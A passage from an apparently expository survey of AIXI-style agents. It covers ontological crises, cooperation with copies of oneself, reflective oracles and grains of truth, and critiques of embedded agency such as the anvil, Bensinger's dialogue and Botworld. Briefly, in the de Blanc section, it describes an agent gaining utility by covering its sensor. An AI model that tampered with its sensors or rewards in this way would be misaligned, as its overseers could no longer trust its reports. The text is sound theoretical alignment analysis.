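Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions apply to histories, so they do not help an agent whose goal concerns the world behind its observations. Mennen's version concerns the world, but it requires *u* to find the plants in any program, without a label for the part that represents them. One program might simulate a greenhouse leaf by leaf, another might track only atoms, and a third might calculate camera images without representing any objects.

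De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied this problem for the Singularity Institute. When an agent replaces its model of the world, which he called its *ontology*, a goal defined in terms of the old model may lose its meaning. He called this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

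AIXI has no such crises, because its reward arrives in the same form whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc wanted an agent's goal to be about the world itself, so he looked for an automatic way to translate a utility function from an old model to a new one.

De Blanc considered only models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts and the model moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The next state then determines the probabilities of the next observation. For each state of the new model, de Blanc's translation gives a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. The utility of a state of the new model is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities.

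To choose the translation, de Blanc required that each model could stand in for the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating that result back should give an answer close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and corresponding states should lead to similar observations. He measured the discrepancies with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and looked for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

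He tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random translations, improved them by small changes, and reached several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this result, to which the last column adds the outcome for a different goal:

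| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old place 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50 per cent each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should therefore go to the right end of the longer corridor, which agrees with intuition. This is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right end. For a goal in the middle of the corridor, the method produces a half-satisfied state that nobody specified, and it is hard to say whether this is correct. The translation also loses information about the extra place. Translating new place 3 into the old model and back gives place 3 again with a probability of only 28 per cent.

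De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. AIXI considers infinitely many programs, many with infinitely many states, so it does not directly fit the method.

The method would also fail in the damp cloth case. Suppose the old model has two states, moist soil with a reading of 50 per cent and dry soil with a reading of 10 per cent, and utility depends on the soil being moist. The new model adds a third state, dry soil with a damp cloth over the sensor and a reading of 50 per cent. Because the method matches states partly by their observations, it would translate this third state as moist soil and give it full utility. The agent could again gain utility by tampering with the sensor, even though its goal was meant to be about the soil.

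In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes that designers specify the objects they care about and that the agent look for matching objects in the model it learns, so the first model need not be complete. The difficulty is writing a specification that picks out the right things in a model that does not exist yet. In his later book, Hibbard expects future AI systems to learn models more complex than human mental models, which would make such specifications harder to check. He also argues that people cannot adequately describe their values by any set of rules, so an AI should learn them statistically.

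Even a perfect translation would only preserve the designers' original goal, and none of these results determines what that goal should be. The Singularity Institute proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky (2004) presented this as the objective of Friendly AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, but the Institute acknowledged in its research plan that the idea "has only been presented informally".

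## AIXI facing copies of itself

Replacing the reward with a utility function changes an AIXI-like agent's goals but not its hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the world as a program, and no program computes AIXI, so none of the hypotheses can fully describe AIXI. This limitation may never matter in a greenhouse, but it does once the world contains a second AIXI, because the agent then has to predict it.

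### The challenge of 2003

In 2003 Yudkowsky told the AGI mailing list that he had a test which AIXItl would fail, but which a kind of rational reasoning unavailable to AIXItl would pass. He said the test was "intuitively fair" and physically feasible, and that it had important parallels in the real world. Only reward would count as success, so nobody could dismiss the test as a dispute about Friendliness.

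Legg tried to guess what it was. He suggested that one might give the agent a series of mathematical statements, some like the sentence in Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and reward it for saying correctly which were true. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do what no machine can, and Legg suspected that his guess was too close to this argument.

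Yudkowsky's objection was not that AIXItl lacks mathematical ability, and he expected it to do well on Legg's test. A machine can prove as well as a person can that if a formal system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. People who go further and call the sentence true are relying on experience, since nobody has yet found a contradiction in ordinary mathematics. AIXItl can learn from experience too. It would probably begin with a rule that resembles a standard set of axioms, lose reward on a Gödel sentence, and move to a richer rule. Yudkowsky thought it would "far outperform" a human mind restricted to the same program length and running time.

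Yudkowsky had written that humans can easily earn the maximum reward on some physically realizable problems that AIXI cannot solve even in principle. Goertzel answered that he neither saw this nor believed it, and added that he had not thought very hard about AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that he had seen the flaw as soon as he read the definition, because AIXI's decision process "can't handle Golden correlations", an idea he had explained to only two people. He offered the challenge so that others could check his conclusion without first learning the theory behind it.

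A Golden correlation is the link between the decisions of minds that follow the same or similar mathematical procedures. Under Yudkowsky's "Golden Law", an agent evaluates an action as if every sufficiently similar decision process also produced it. An agent can follow this rule without caring about anyone else's welfare. Dai pointed out that game theorists do not generally accept "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's related principle that rational players in the same position should expect to make the same choice. Yudkowsky answered that Dai's own definition of expected utility already implied superrationality, since it weighted each state of the world by its probability if the agent chose a given course. Dai's archive of the Extropians mailing list includes a message with Yudkowsky's disagreement with the game theorists and a call for a "timeless formulation of decision theory".

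### One round against a copy

Later descriptions identify the challenge as a *Prisoner's Dilemma* against the agent's own copy. In this game, two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's reward depends on both choices:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 5 | 1 |

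Suppose the agent treats its copy as an outside program whose move does not depend on what the agent decides. If this program cooperates with probability *p*, the agent expects 3*p* from cooperating and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p*. The copy makes the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

An agent that follows the Golden Law instead compares only two results, 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, because its copy will make the same choice it does. Both therefore cooperate, and each gets 3.

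The match need not be perfect for cooperation to be the better choice. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 3*s* on average and defecting is worth *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*. Cooperating is therefore better when *s* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

A person facing an exact duplicate in an identical room could reach the cooperative answer just by noticing that both are about to go through the same reasoning, without simulating the duplicate's brain. AIXItl cannot simulate its copy either, because that would take far longer than the *t* steps it allows each program. Its failure is hard to attribute to a shortage of computing power, since AIXItl as a whole uses vastly more than the bounded human in Yudkowsky's comparison.

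A single round is still arguably a poor test of a learning agent. AIXI starts out knowing almost nothing, so it has no reason yet to think the other player is a copy.

### Whether repetition would help

AIXI can treat the other player's move as dependent on its own. Its hypotheses take its actions as input, and in one very simple hypothesis the other player always makes the same move as AIXI, so AIXI receives a reward of 3 whenever it cooperates and 1 whenever it defects.

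Suppose AIXI considers only the mirror and two fixed opponents, gives each a weight of 1/3, and cares only about the next reward:

| Hypothesis | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| The other player is a mirror | 3 | 1 |
| The other player always cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| The other player always defects | 0 | 1 |

In the first round, cooperating has an expected reward of 2 and defecting has 7/3, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and the reward of 1 rules out the opponent that always cooperates. In the second round, cooperating has an expected reward of 1.5 and defecting has 1, so both copies cooperate. They each get 3, which leaves only the mirror, and they cooperate from then on. If the mirror had started with half the total weight and the other two opponents with a quarter each, both copies would have cooperated in the first round, because cooperating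 would have had an expected reward of 2.25 and defecting 2.

Both copies run the same program on the same history, so they always make the same move and the mirror hypothesis never makes a wrong prediction. It is wrong only about what would happen if the copies made different moves. AIXI can therefore learn to cooperate with its copy without knowing that it is facing one.

This success is fragile. Suppose the copies have cooperated from the first round. The history then fits both the mirror and *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that starts by cooperating and afterwards repeats the other player's last move. In the final round, defecting yields 1 against a mirror and 5 against tit-for-tat, while cooperating yields 3 against either. If tit-for-tat has more than half of the remaining weight, the agent defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. The agent could have distinguished the two hypotheses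 by defecting once in an earlier round. But it may also suspect that a single defection brings permanent punishment, and this can stop it from ever trying, just as an empty threat kept the greenhouse roof closed.

The copies also have to receive the same observations. If one sees the label "player 1" and the other "player 2", or if noise affects one camera, they may start to act differently. AIXI then can't predict its copy by assuming that both take the same action, and it needs a hypothesis about how another AIXI responds to a different history.

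Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI could not solve such problems even in principle is therefore too strong for the repeated game. In a single round, the result depends on how much weight the prior happens to give to environments that copy AIXI's move.

Years later, some readers objected that judging a mind by its play in a few selected games proves little, because any feature that helps in one game can hurt in another. Defenders of the test replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an obscure choice, since it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation. The gap in AIXI's hypotheses appears in any situation, not just this game, where AIXI has to predict another agent as capable as itself.

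### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to the true environment, including the other agents' policies. The agent's predictions then converge on what really happens. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses for an agent that is uncertain which policies in the class the others follow.

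AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not in its own hypothesis class, and two AIXIs playing each other have no guarantee of a grain of truth. The nearly optimal version that Leike and Hutter constructed does not solve this, because it is only limit computable, and a hypothesis in the class must produce its output in finite time and cannot revise it later.

Small classes can have the property. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein, gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The one exception has no chosen round and defects only after the opponent does. The best response to any mixture of these policies is also in the class. Two Bayesian players with such beliefs therefore end up either cooperating forever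 or, after some finite time, defecting forever.

Adding tit-for-tat to the class destroys the property. After a round of mutual defection, every policy in the enlarged class keeps defecting. A Bayesian player who thinks the opponent is probably playing tit-for-tat would do better to cooperate once, which loses one point but may restore a reward of 3 per round. But no policy in the class does this, so the opponent assigns it zero probability. One could add this new policy too, but players would then have new best responses to the larger class.

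Agents with limited computing power compete when they try to predict each other. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* treats sequence prediction as a game between intelligent agents. Hibbard used an analogue of Legg's result about predictors to show that, among agents with enormous resources, the game is an arms race for computing power. His software experiments suggested that the same holds for agents with fewer resources. An agent with much more computing power than its opponent may avoid the problem by simulating its opponent, but neither of two equally powerful agents has that advantage.

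### Reflective oracles

The difficulty remains even with unlimited computing power, as the game of Matching Pennies shows. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that have each other's code and can predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails. But the first can predict that too, so it switches to tails. No pair of definite choices is consistent. If the players try to predict each other by running each other's code, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

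Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players choose at random. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, possibly random, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. But this solution treats players as special objects that the description of the game has to list, whereas real players are made of the same stuff as "rocks or clouds". In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) looked for a way to treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment.

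They began with programs that can toss coins and put questions to an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers yes or no. A question consists of a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a number *p* between 0 and 1. M must finish with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The question is roughly whether M outputs 1 with a probability above *p*. The oracle is *reflective* if its answers follow these rules:

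| Probability that M outputs 1 | The oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Above *p* | Always yes |
| Below *p* | Always no |
| Exactly *p* | Yes or no, possibly at random |

The last rule allows for programs written to contradict the oracle. Such a program might query the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

- If its probability of outputting 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes, so the program would always output 0 and the probability would be 0.
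- If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no, so the program would always output 1 and the probability would be 1.
- If the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer yes half of the time. The program then outputs 1 half of the time, as required.

Only the last case is consistent. A device that always gave a definite answer would be wrong about this program, but the reflective oracle still satisfies its definition. If the program used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time, so that the program output 1 with probability 0.3.

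Other questions have more than one consistent answer. Consider a program that asks the oracle the same question about itself, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is consistent with this program, and so is one that always answers no. The rules therefore allow many different reflective oracles. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that there is at least one that handles every permitted question. For certain finite sets of questions, they also gave a simpler proof that treats the questions as players in a game, where any Nash equilibrium gives a consistent set of answers.

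An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to choose between them. It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

where *u*(0) and *u*(1) are the utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about this program with a threshold of 1/2, and takes action 1 after a yes and action 0 after a no. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, which count as utilities of 1 and 0.75. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.375, the oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20. If the outcome depends on other agents, the utilities are expected values, and the program that calculates them can include those agents. The agent asks only one question and never has to run their code itself, so no endless chain of simulations begins.

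Fallenstein and colleagues proved that when several such agents interact, they play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

In a single Prisoner's Dilemma this does not produce cooperation. If action 1 is defection and the payoffs are divided by 5 to fit the scale, defecting is better by (1 + *c*)/5 when the copy cooperates with probability *c*. The agent's small program then outputs 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.7, so the oracle always answers yes. Both copies defect and get 1, although each can now predict the other correctly.

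This is because these agents use *causal decision theory*, which evaluates an action by what it causes. When an agent compares its possible moves, it treats the copy's move as fixed. Yudkowsky's challenge therefore combined two separate faults. AIXI cannot fully describe its copy, and it gives no special weight to the fact that the copy decides the same way it does. A reflective oracle lets an agent describe its copy but doesn't change how the agent chooses.

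### What reflective AIXI achieves

In the same year, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define new versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI. This reflective AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle. The agent is also such a program, so its hypotheses can include worlds containing other agents like it.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* built on this construction to find a class far larger than the one in the toy example. It contains every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies for suitable beliefs about the class. The paper also proved that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so the solution can be approximated but not computed exactly.

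A reflective AIXI that has a grain of truth can still play badly in an unknown environment because, like an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, it can fail to explore. Agents that use Thompson sampling do better. When several of them share an unknown computable environment, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small margin by changing its policy alone.

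This guarantee also does not ensure cooperation. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and a reward counts for γ times as much with each round of delay. If each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, continued cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defecting is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). When γ is at least 1/2, neither agent gains by defecting first, so permanent cooperation is an equilibrium. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, with a third of the reward, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will reach.

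In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the work on limit-computable grains of truth to a broad range of computable games, whether or not the players know the rules in advance. The agents still have unlimited computing power, and nobody knows how such an agent would approach improving its own program.

### Agents that predict themselves

Reflective AIXI can consider other agents like itself, but its own next action remains an input that it chooses freely. Self-AIXI, first described in 2023, is also uncertain about its own policy. It has one set of weighted hypotheses about the environment and another about how it will act. It compares only its possible next actions and predicts what it will do after each, instead of searching the whole tree of future choices.

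In the earlier example with three programs and two steps, AIXI values starting with *a* at 11/7, or about 1.57, because it assumes that it will make the best choice in the second step. If Self-AIXI expects to make the best choice only 80 per cent of the time, it values starting with *a* at 4/7 × 1.8 + 3/7 × 0.8, or about 1.37, and starting with *b* at about 1.23. It still chooses *a*. As it observes itself choosing well, its prediction rises towards 100 per cent and its estimate approaches AIXI's.

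Under suitable assumptions, Self-AIXI's performance provably converges to AIXI's. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about itself include an optimal policy. Satisfying this assumption is another version of the grain-of-truth problem, and Wyeth and his co-authors showed in 2025 that reflective oracles can do it. But Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it can't infer anything about a copy's choice from its own.

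*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, 2025) joins the two sets of beliefs. Each hypothesis in its framework is a whole *universe*, which includes the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions together with its observations, so each can be evidence about the other. If it learns that it tends to cooperate in a certain situation, it can expect similar agents to cooperate there too.

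Agents can be similar because they share an origin, as when several AI systems run on the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. The agent does not need to see another agent's code to use this similarity. Earlier proposals for cooperation between programs often assumed that the players could read each other's source code, or gave them a single number for how similar they were.

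The prior itself favors some similarity between the two players. Suppose that describing an agent takes 1,000 bits and adding an exact copy takes 10 more. A universe with two copies has a weight of about 2^−1010, while a universe with the agent and one particular other agent of the same length has a weight of about 2^−2000. There are up to 2^1000 such other agents, so together they outweigh the copy by about 1,000 to 1. If the agent's beliefs about the other player were independent of its beliefs about itself, an exact copy would start with odds of only about 1 to 2^1000.

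Evidence can quickly offset a factor of 1,000. Suppose the other player has made the same choice as the agent ten times, and an unrelated program would have done so half the time. The odds that the other player is a copy are then about even, so the chance that its next choice matches the agent's is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2, or 75 per cent. This is above the 5/7 (about 71 per cent) needed for cooperation. With only nine matches, the chance would be about 67 per cent, and the agent would defect.

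Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always produces some positive dependence between the agent's policy and its environment. This dependence may be too weak to produce cooperation, as the threshold of 5/7 shows. When the agent is certain that it faces an exact twin, however, the choice is again between payoffs of 3 and 1, so it cooperates. It is following *evidential decision theory*, under which an agent takes the action that it would be the best news to learn it had taken. Yudkowsky had asked for the same result in 2003, when he wanted agents to take account of Golden correlations. A causal decision theorist would still object that the agent's move does not cause the twin's, and that defecting earns more against either move.

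The new framework does not guarantee that similar agents will cooperate over repeated rounds either. If the agents' beliefs have a grain of truth, their behaviour converges to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs about the universe and its similarity to the others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about the results of actions that nobody takes. If two agents both believe that the other would defect regardless, each defects to get 1 rather than 0, and their rewards are always consistent with that belief. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which agents respond to their true similarity, but they prove convergence only to the subjective kind. They rely on reflective oracles to supply the grain of truth, so no computer can run their ideal agent exactly.

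## AIXI as a physical machine inside its environment

An agent that can describe other agents may still misunderstand the computer it runs on. In none of AIXI's hypotheses can the environment change the tape on which the agent calculates, but a real machine is exposed to its environment. Heat can flip bits in its memory, people can replace its software, and a heavy enough object can crush it.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison between AIXI and someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents *dualistic* and give the example of Alexei. They contrast him with Emmy, an embedded agent made of the same material as the rest of her world. A dualistic agent has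 to be larger than its environment and rarely needs to reason about itself. Emmy is smaller than her world and can also face dangers from inside herself, for instance if she starts a powerful subprogram whose goals differ from hers.

### What the boundary leaves out

Suppose the greenhouse computer has ten steps left and receives a reward of 0.6 per step with its cooling fan on. Switching the fan off gives the pumps more power and raises the reward to 0.7, but the heat corrupts the computer's memory after the first step, and the damaged program then receives only 0.2 per step. Leaving the fan on yields a total of 6, and switching it off yields 0.7 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.5.

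AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every future step, so it assumes that the agent will always choose the best action. Under any hypothesis in which the pumps keep working normally, switching off the fan is therefore worth 10 × 0.7 = 7, and AIXI switches it off.

AIXI can still represent the danger through some of its programs, in which the pumps stop responding to commands once the fan is off and the reward falls to 0.2. These programs predict the rewards correctly but model the wrong cause. If they have more than about 22 per cent of the weight, AIXI leaves the fan on. Much of the argument about AIXI as a physical machine concerns whether such programs can gain enough weight before the damage happens.

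### The anvil

In a late-2000s comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky rejected the claim that AIXItl would be a working AI if we had enough computing time. He predicted that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually drop an anvil on their own heads to see what happened, because some hypothesis would predict a reward for it and neither agent could conceive of an outside event that changes its own computation. For the same reason, he thought AIXI could not understand drugs, apparently meaning that drugs change how the user thinks. Hutter had instead compared tampering with the reward signal to drug abuse.

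Whether AIXI drops the anvil depends on the probabilities it gives to different outcomes. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and normally receives a reward of 0.6 per step, for a total of 600. Dropping the anvil takes one step, which brings no reward. If AIXI gives a 1 per cent chance to a reward of 1 at every later step and a 99 per cent chance to no change, the expected total from dropping the anvil is about 603, so AIXI drops it. If it also gives a 1 per cent chance to a permanent reward of 0, lowering the chance of no change to 98 per cent, the expected total falls to about 597 and AIXI does not drop it. Yudkowsky's prediction is plausible for an agent that knows little about anvils, but he did not prove it.

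He also said that AIXI's mathematics assumes the agent always gets a chance to win back what it has lost. Hutter's theorem about ergodic environments does assume this, but AIXI's definition does not, and many of AIXI's hypotheses contain traps that no agent can escape.

### Bensinger's dialogue

In 2014 Rob Bensinger developed the remark into a longer argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, an imaginary dialogue in which Xia, a defender of AIXI, suggests repairs and Bensinger rejects them, drawing on Yudkowsky's arguments. Bensinger had already described three symptoms of AIXI's dualism: it cannot predict its own death, its goals concern only its own inputs, and it has no reason to improve its own hardware.

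Xia first suggests a scanner that reads the machine's own transistors and adds the results to AIXI's observations. AIXI could then learn in detail how its hardware behaves. Bensinger answers that AIXI would predict the scanner's readings correctly but still calculate its future actions as if its memories could not change.

Xia then proposes training. People could lower the reward a little whenever the robot lifts an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger has several objections:

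- The robot learns what its trainers consider dangerous. If it expects them to overlook an unusual threat, it expects no punishment and has no reason to avoid it.
- Small punishments do not rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and AIXI might jump to find out.
- AIXI may notice that every punishment follows a hand moving towards a button, and test what happens when nobody is there.
- A robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge of the cliff, where a single wrong movement is fatal.

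Another fix is to allow programs that halt and treat halting as death. Bensinger replies that a program needs extra instructions to halt, so a simpler program that doesn't halt will always fit the same history. Xia points out that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a Solomonoff predictor might well predict 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger doubts that a robot's complicated history before its first fatal accident would resemble such a countdown.

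His argument about length shows only that halting programs start with less weight, and the size of the difference matters. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the odds against halting are about a million to one, and AIXI can practically ignore the possibility. If they take 3 bits, the odds are 8 to 1, and the danger would affect many decisions.

Bensinger wanted to replace Solomonoff's hypotheses with descriptions of whole universes, each combined with a *bridge hypothesis*, a rule that links physical events in that universe to the agent's own experiences. The agent would look for the simplest universe that contains something like itself. He had no mathematics for this, and Xia objects that the alternative might have worse faults. Bensinger conceded that the worry was reasonable, but thought it did not make AIXI any less flawed.

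### A game that AIXItl cannot win

Soares illustrated the criticism the same year with a game in Botworld, a simulated grid of robots that can read one another's programs. The game has two cells and lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and another called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the total value of everything that robots in the left cell hold at the end.

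Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's, but only if Rob commits itself in advance. Omega is too simple to simulate Rob, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory and checks that they contain a short program of a fixed form. A winning game goes like this:

1. Rob moves to the right cell.
2. Rob fills the eight registers with a program that will drop its cargo in the next step and do nothing else, and Omega checks them.
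3. Both robots drop their cargo.
4. Rob picks up the $100.
5. Rob returns to the left cell.

Suppose Rob's computer runs AIXItl. Soares let it play the game repeatedly and keep its memory so that it could learn the rules. It never gets the $100, however long it trains. AIXItl chooses only what goes into one output register. Its own program occupies the others and never changes, so AIXItl cannot produce the pattern Omega requires, even by accident.

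The game can seem rigged because Omega reads the agent's code, so Soares added a case without code-reading. If Rob and Omega cooperate, each gets 2. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats up its computer. A cautious Omega defects whenever Rob heats up, which leaves each with 1. Rob does best to cooperate without calculating much, but AIXItl runs a vast number of programs at every step whatever it decides to do, so it can't control the heat it gives off.

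AIXItl could win the first game from outside by designing a program for Rob. Soares accepted this, but his criticism was of AIXItl as a model of a machine inside the world. One could connect AIXItl's output to its own program registers, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, and nobody could guarantee that the program it wrote for itself would still model its environment.

Readers of his argument questioned how much the games prove. One suggested running AIXItl on a software layer that treats each of AIXItl's actions as a complete new program for Rob, runs that program, and then restores AIXItl from a backup. AIXItl could then make the commitment, but it would not know about the backup and could not protect it. Another reader argued that any agent with free access to its own code and little knowledge of the world would probably wreck itself. Soares's winning program avoids this because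 its programmer already knew the rules of the game.

### What an agent can learn before it is too late

An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that the critics were wrong to ask that AIXI fully understand its own workings. AIXI cannot do this, and perhaps no agent can. But it can learn how its rewards depend on its actions, and this may be enough to protect it. AIXI can also predict an endless series of black images with the lowest reward, and the specialist saw no real difference between that and the end of all observations. If damage changes the robot's movements in a computable way, some program describes a world in which the same commands have those new effects.

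Small accidents can provide evidence for such a program. Suppose the greenhouse fan has failed briefly ten times, and the rewards dropped each time. One program predicts a drop whenever the computer gets hot, and another treats each drop as a coincidence with a probability of 1/2. The ten drops multiply the odds of the first program relative to the second by 1,024, which could easily raise the first program's probability above the 22 per cent needed to keep the fan on.

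Other machines can provide evidence too. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* imagined several copies of AIXItl in a room, each able to read the others' observations and rewards. If an anvil hit one, the rest would receive garbage from it and could conclude that anvils do this to machines like themselves. Bensinger's side answered that the survivors' own inputs never stop, so they have still not experienced death. That is true, but the survivors only need to predict that an anvil would lower their own rewards.

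Designers can also supply knowledge directly, either by keeping the machine in a safe laboratory until it has learned some physics or by starting it with a prior under which all rewards end if certain parts break. The second method is harder because AIXI's programs do not label anything as "the computer", the same difficulty designers would face in defining a goal about living plants.

None of this covers a fatal first mistake unlike anything in the agent's history. If no anvil has ever fallen near the agent, a program in which anvils are harmless and one in which they are fatal have made the same predictions so far, so their relative weights are still those of the prior. An anvil landing on the machine would show which program is right, but it would destroy the machine before it could learn from the result. Damage to memory raises a similar problem even when the machine survives, because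 it may erase the record of the punishment.

Any learner can make a fatal mistake, and one commenter remarked that his children would have made one long ago if their parents had not been watching. But people who have seen others die can apply the lesson to themselves because they believe they are the same kind of thing as those who died. AIXI has to infer this connection from its observations and rewards, and nobody has shown that it always does so in time.

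### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring instead assumed that the agent is part of the world from the beginning. Their 2011 paper on the delusion box had already let the environment rewrite the agent's program. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) went further in two stages.

A *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory in the environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run, which may be different. An unlimited computer outside the world still does the agent's calculations. For a *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment does these calculations too, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as its world allows. The best such agent is

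$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1 \ldots \pi_{t-1}) \left[ \gamma_t\, u(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t) + V(\pi_1 \ldots \pi_t) \right]$$

Here π₁ is the program the designers install, at most *l* bits long, and πₜ is what the environment has turned it into by step *t*. The function ρ gives the probability of each change, *u* is the utility, and γₜ is the weight of step *t*.

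Orseau and Ring's formula has a single maximum, over the initial program, whereas AIXI's has one for every future action. The rest of their formula sums over what the environment may do. They concluded that only the process that produces the first program, such as a team of programmers, makes a genuine choice. In the fan example, a program that switches off the fan would be worth 2.5 rather than 7, because ρ includes the damage to its memory, so the designers would install one that leaves the fan on.

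Orseau and Ring illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and it receives a reward of 1 for each step the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and with enough cells, that square might have to learn about its surroundings and react to them.

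If rewards can depend on the agent's code, an environment can give one particular agent a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can be as good as all others in every environment, even in the long run. After the first step, it may also be unclear which part of the world is still the agent. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the extreme version seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is useful as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The formula leaves designers the hard work of finding a ρ that predicts well enough what their world will do to every possible program.

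### Missing probability as the chance of death

AIXI's mathematics already contains something that resembles death. When some of its programs stop producing observations, the probabilities it assigns to the possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpreted the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. They proved that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to adding a "death state" with a reward of 0.

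Bensinger's claim that AIXI cannot expect to die therefore fits Hutter's original formula, but not the later definitions that also count rewards received before a program stops. Under those definitions, an early stop can lower the value of an action.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter also proved that the longer AIXI survives, the safer it believes its environment to be. Its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows approaches zero, whatever the true risk. If it initially considers two worlds equally likely, a safe one and one with a 10 per cent chance of death at each step, it starts with an estimate of 5 per cent. After 50 steps the odds of the dangerous world have fallen to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 to 194, and the estimate is about 0.05 per cent. This inference is correct given the evidence, since few agents would last 50 steps in the dangerous world. But an agent that did would be just as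 confident, and would still face a 10 per cent risk at the next step.

The estimate can stay high for actions that AIXI does not take. Martin, Everitt and Hutter gave an example, which weakens the prediction that AIXI must eventually try the anvil. An agent that initially considers the anvil deadly may never test it, just as a dogmatic prior can keep the greenhouse roof closed forever. However, the missing probability comes from programs that stop, and the definition does not link their stopping to the destruction of a particular computer.

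### An AIXI that also predicts its own actions

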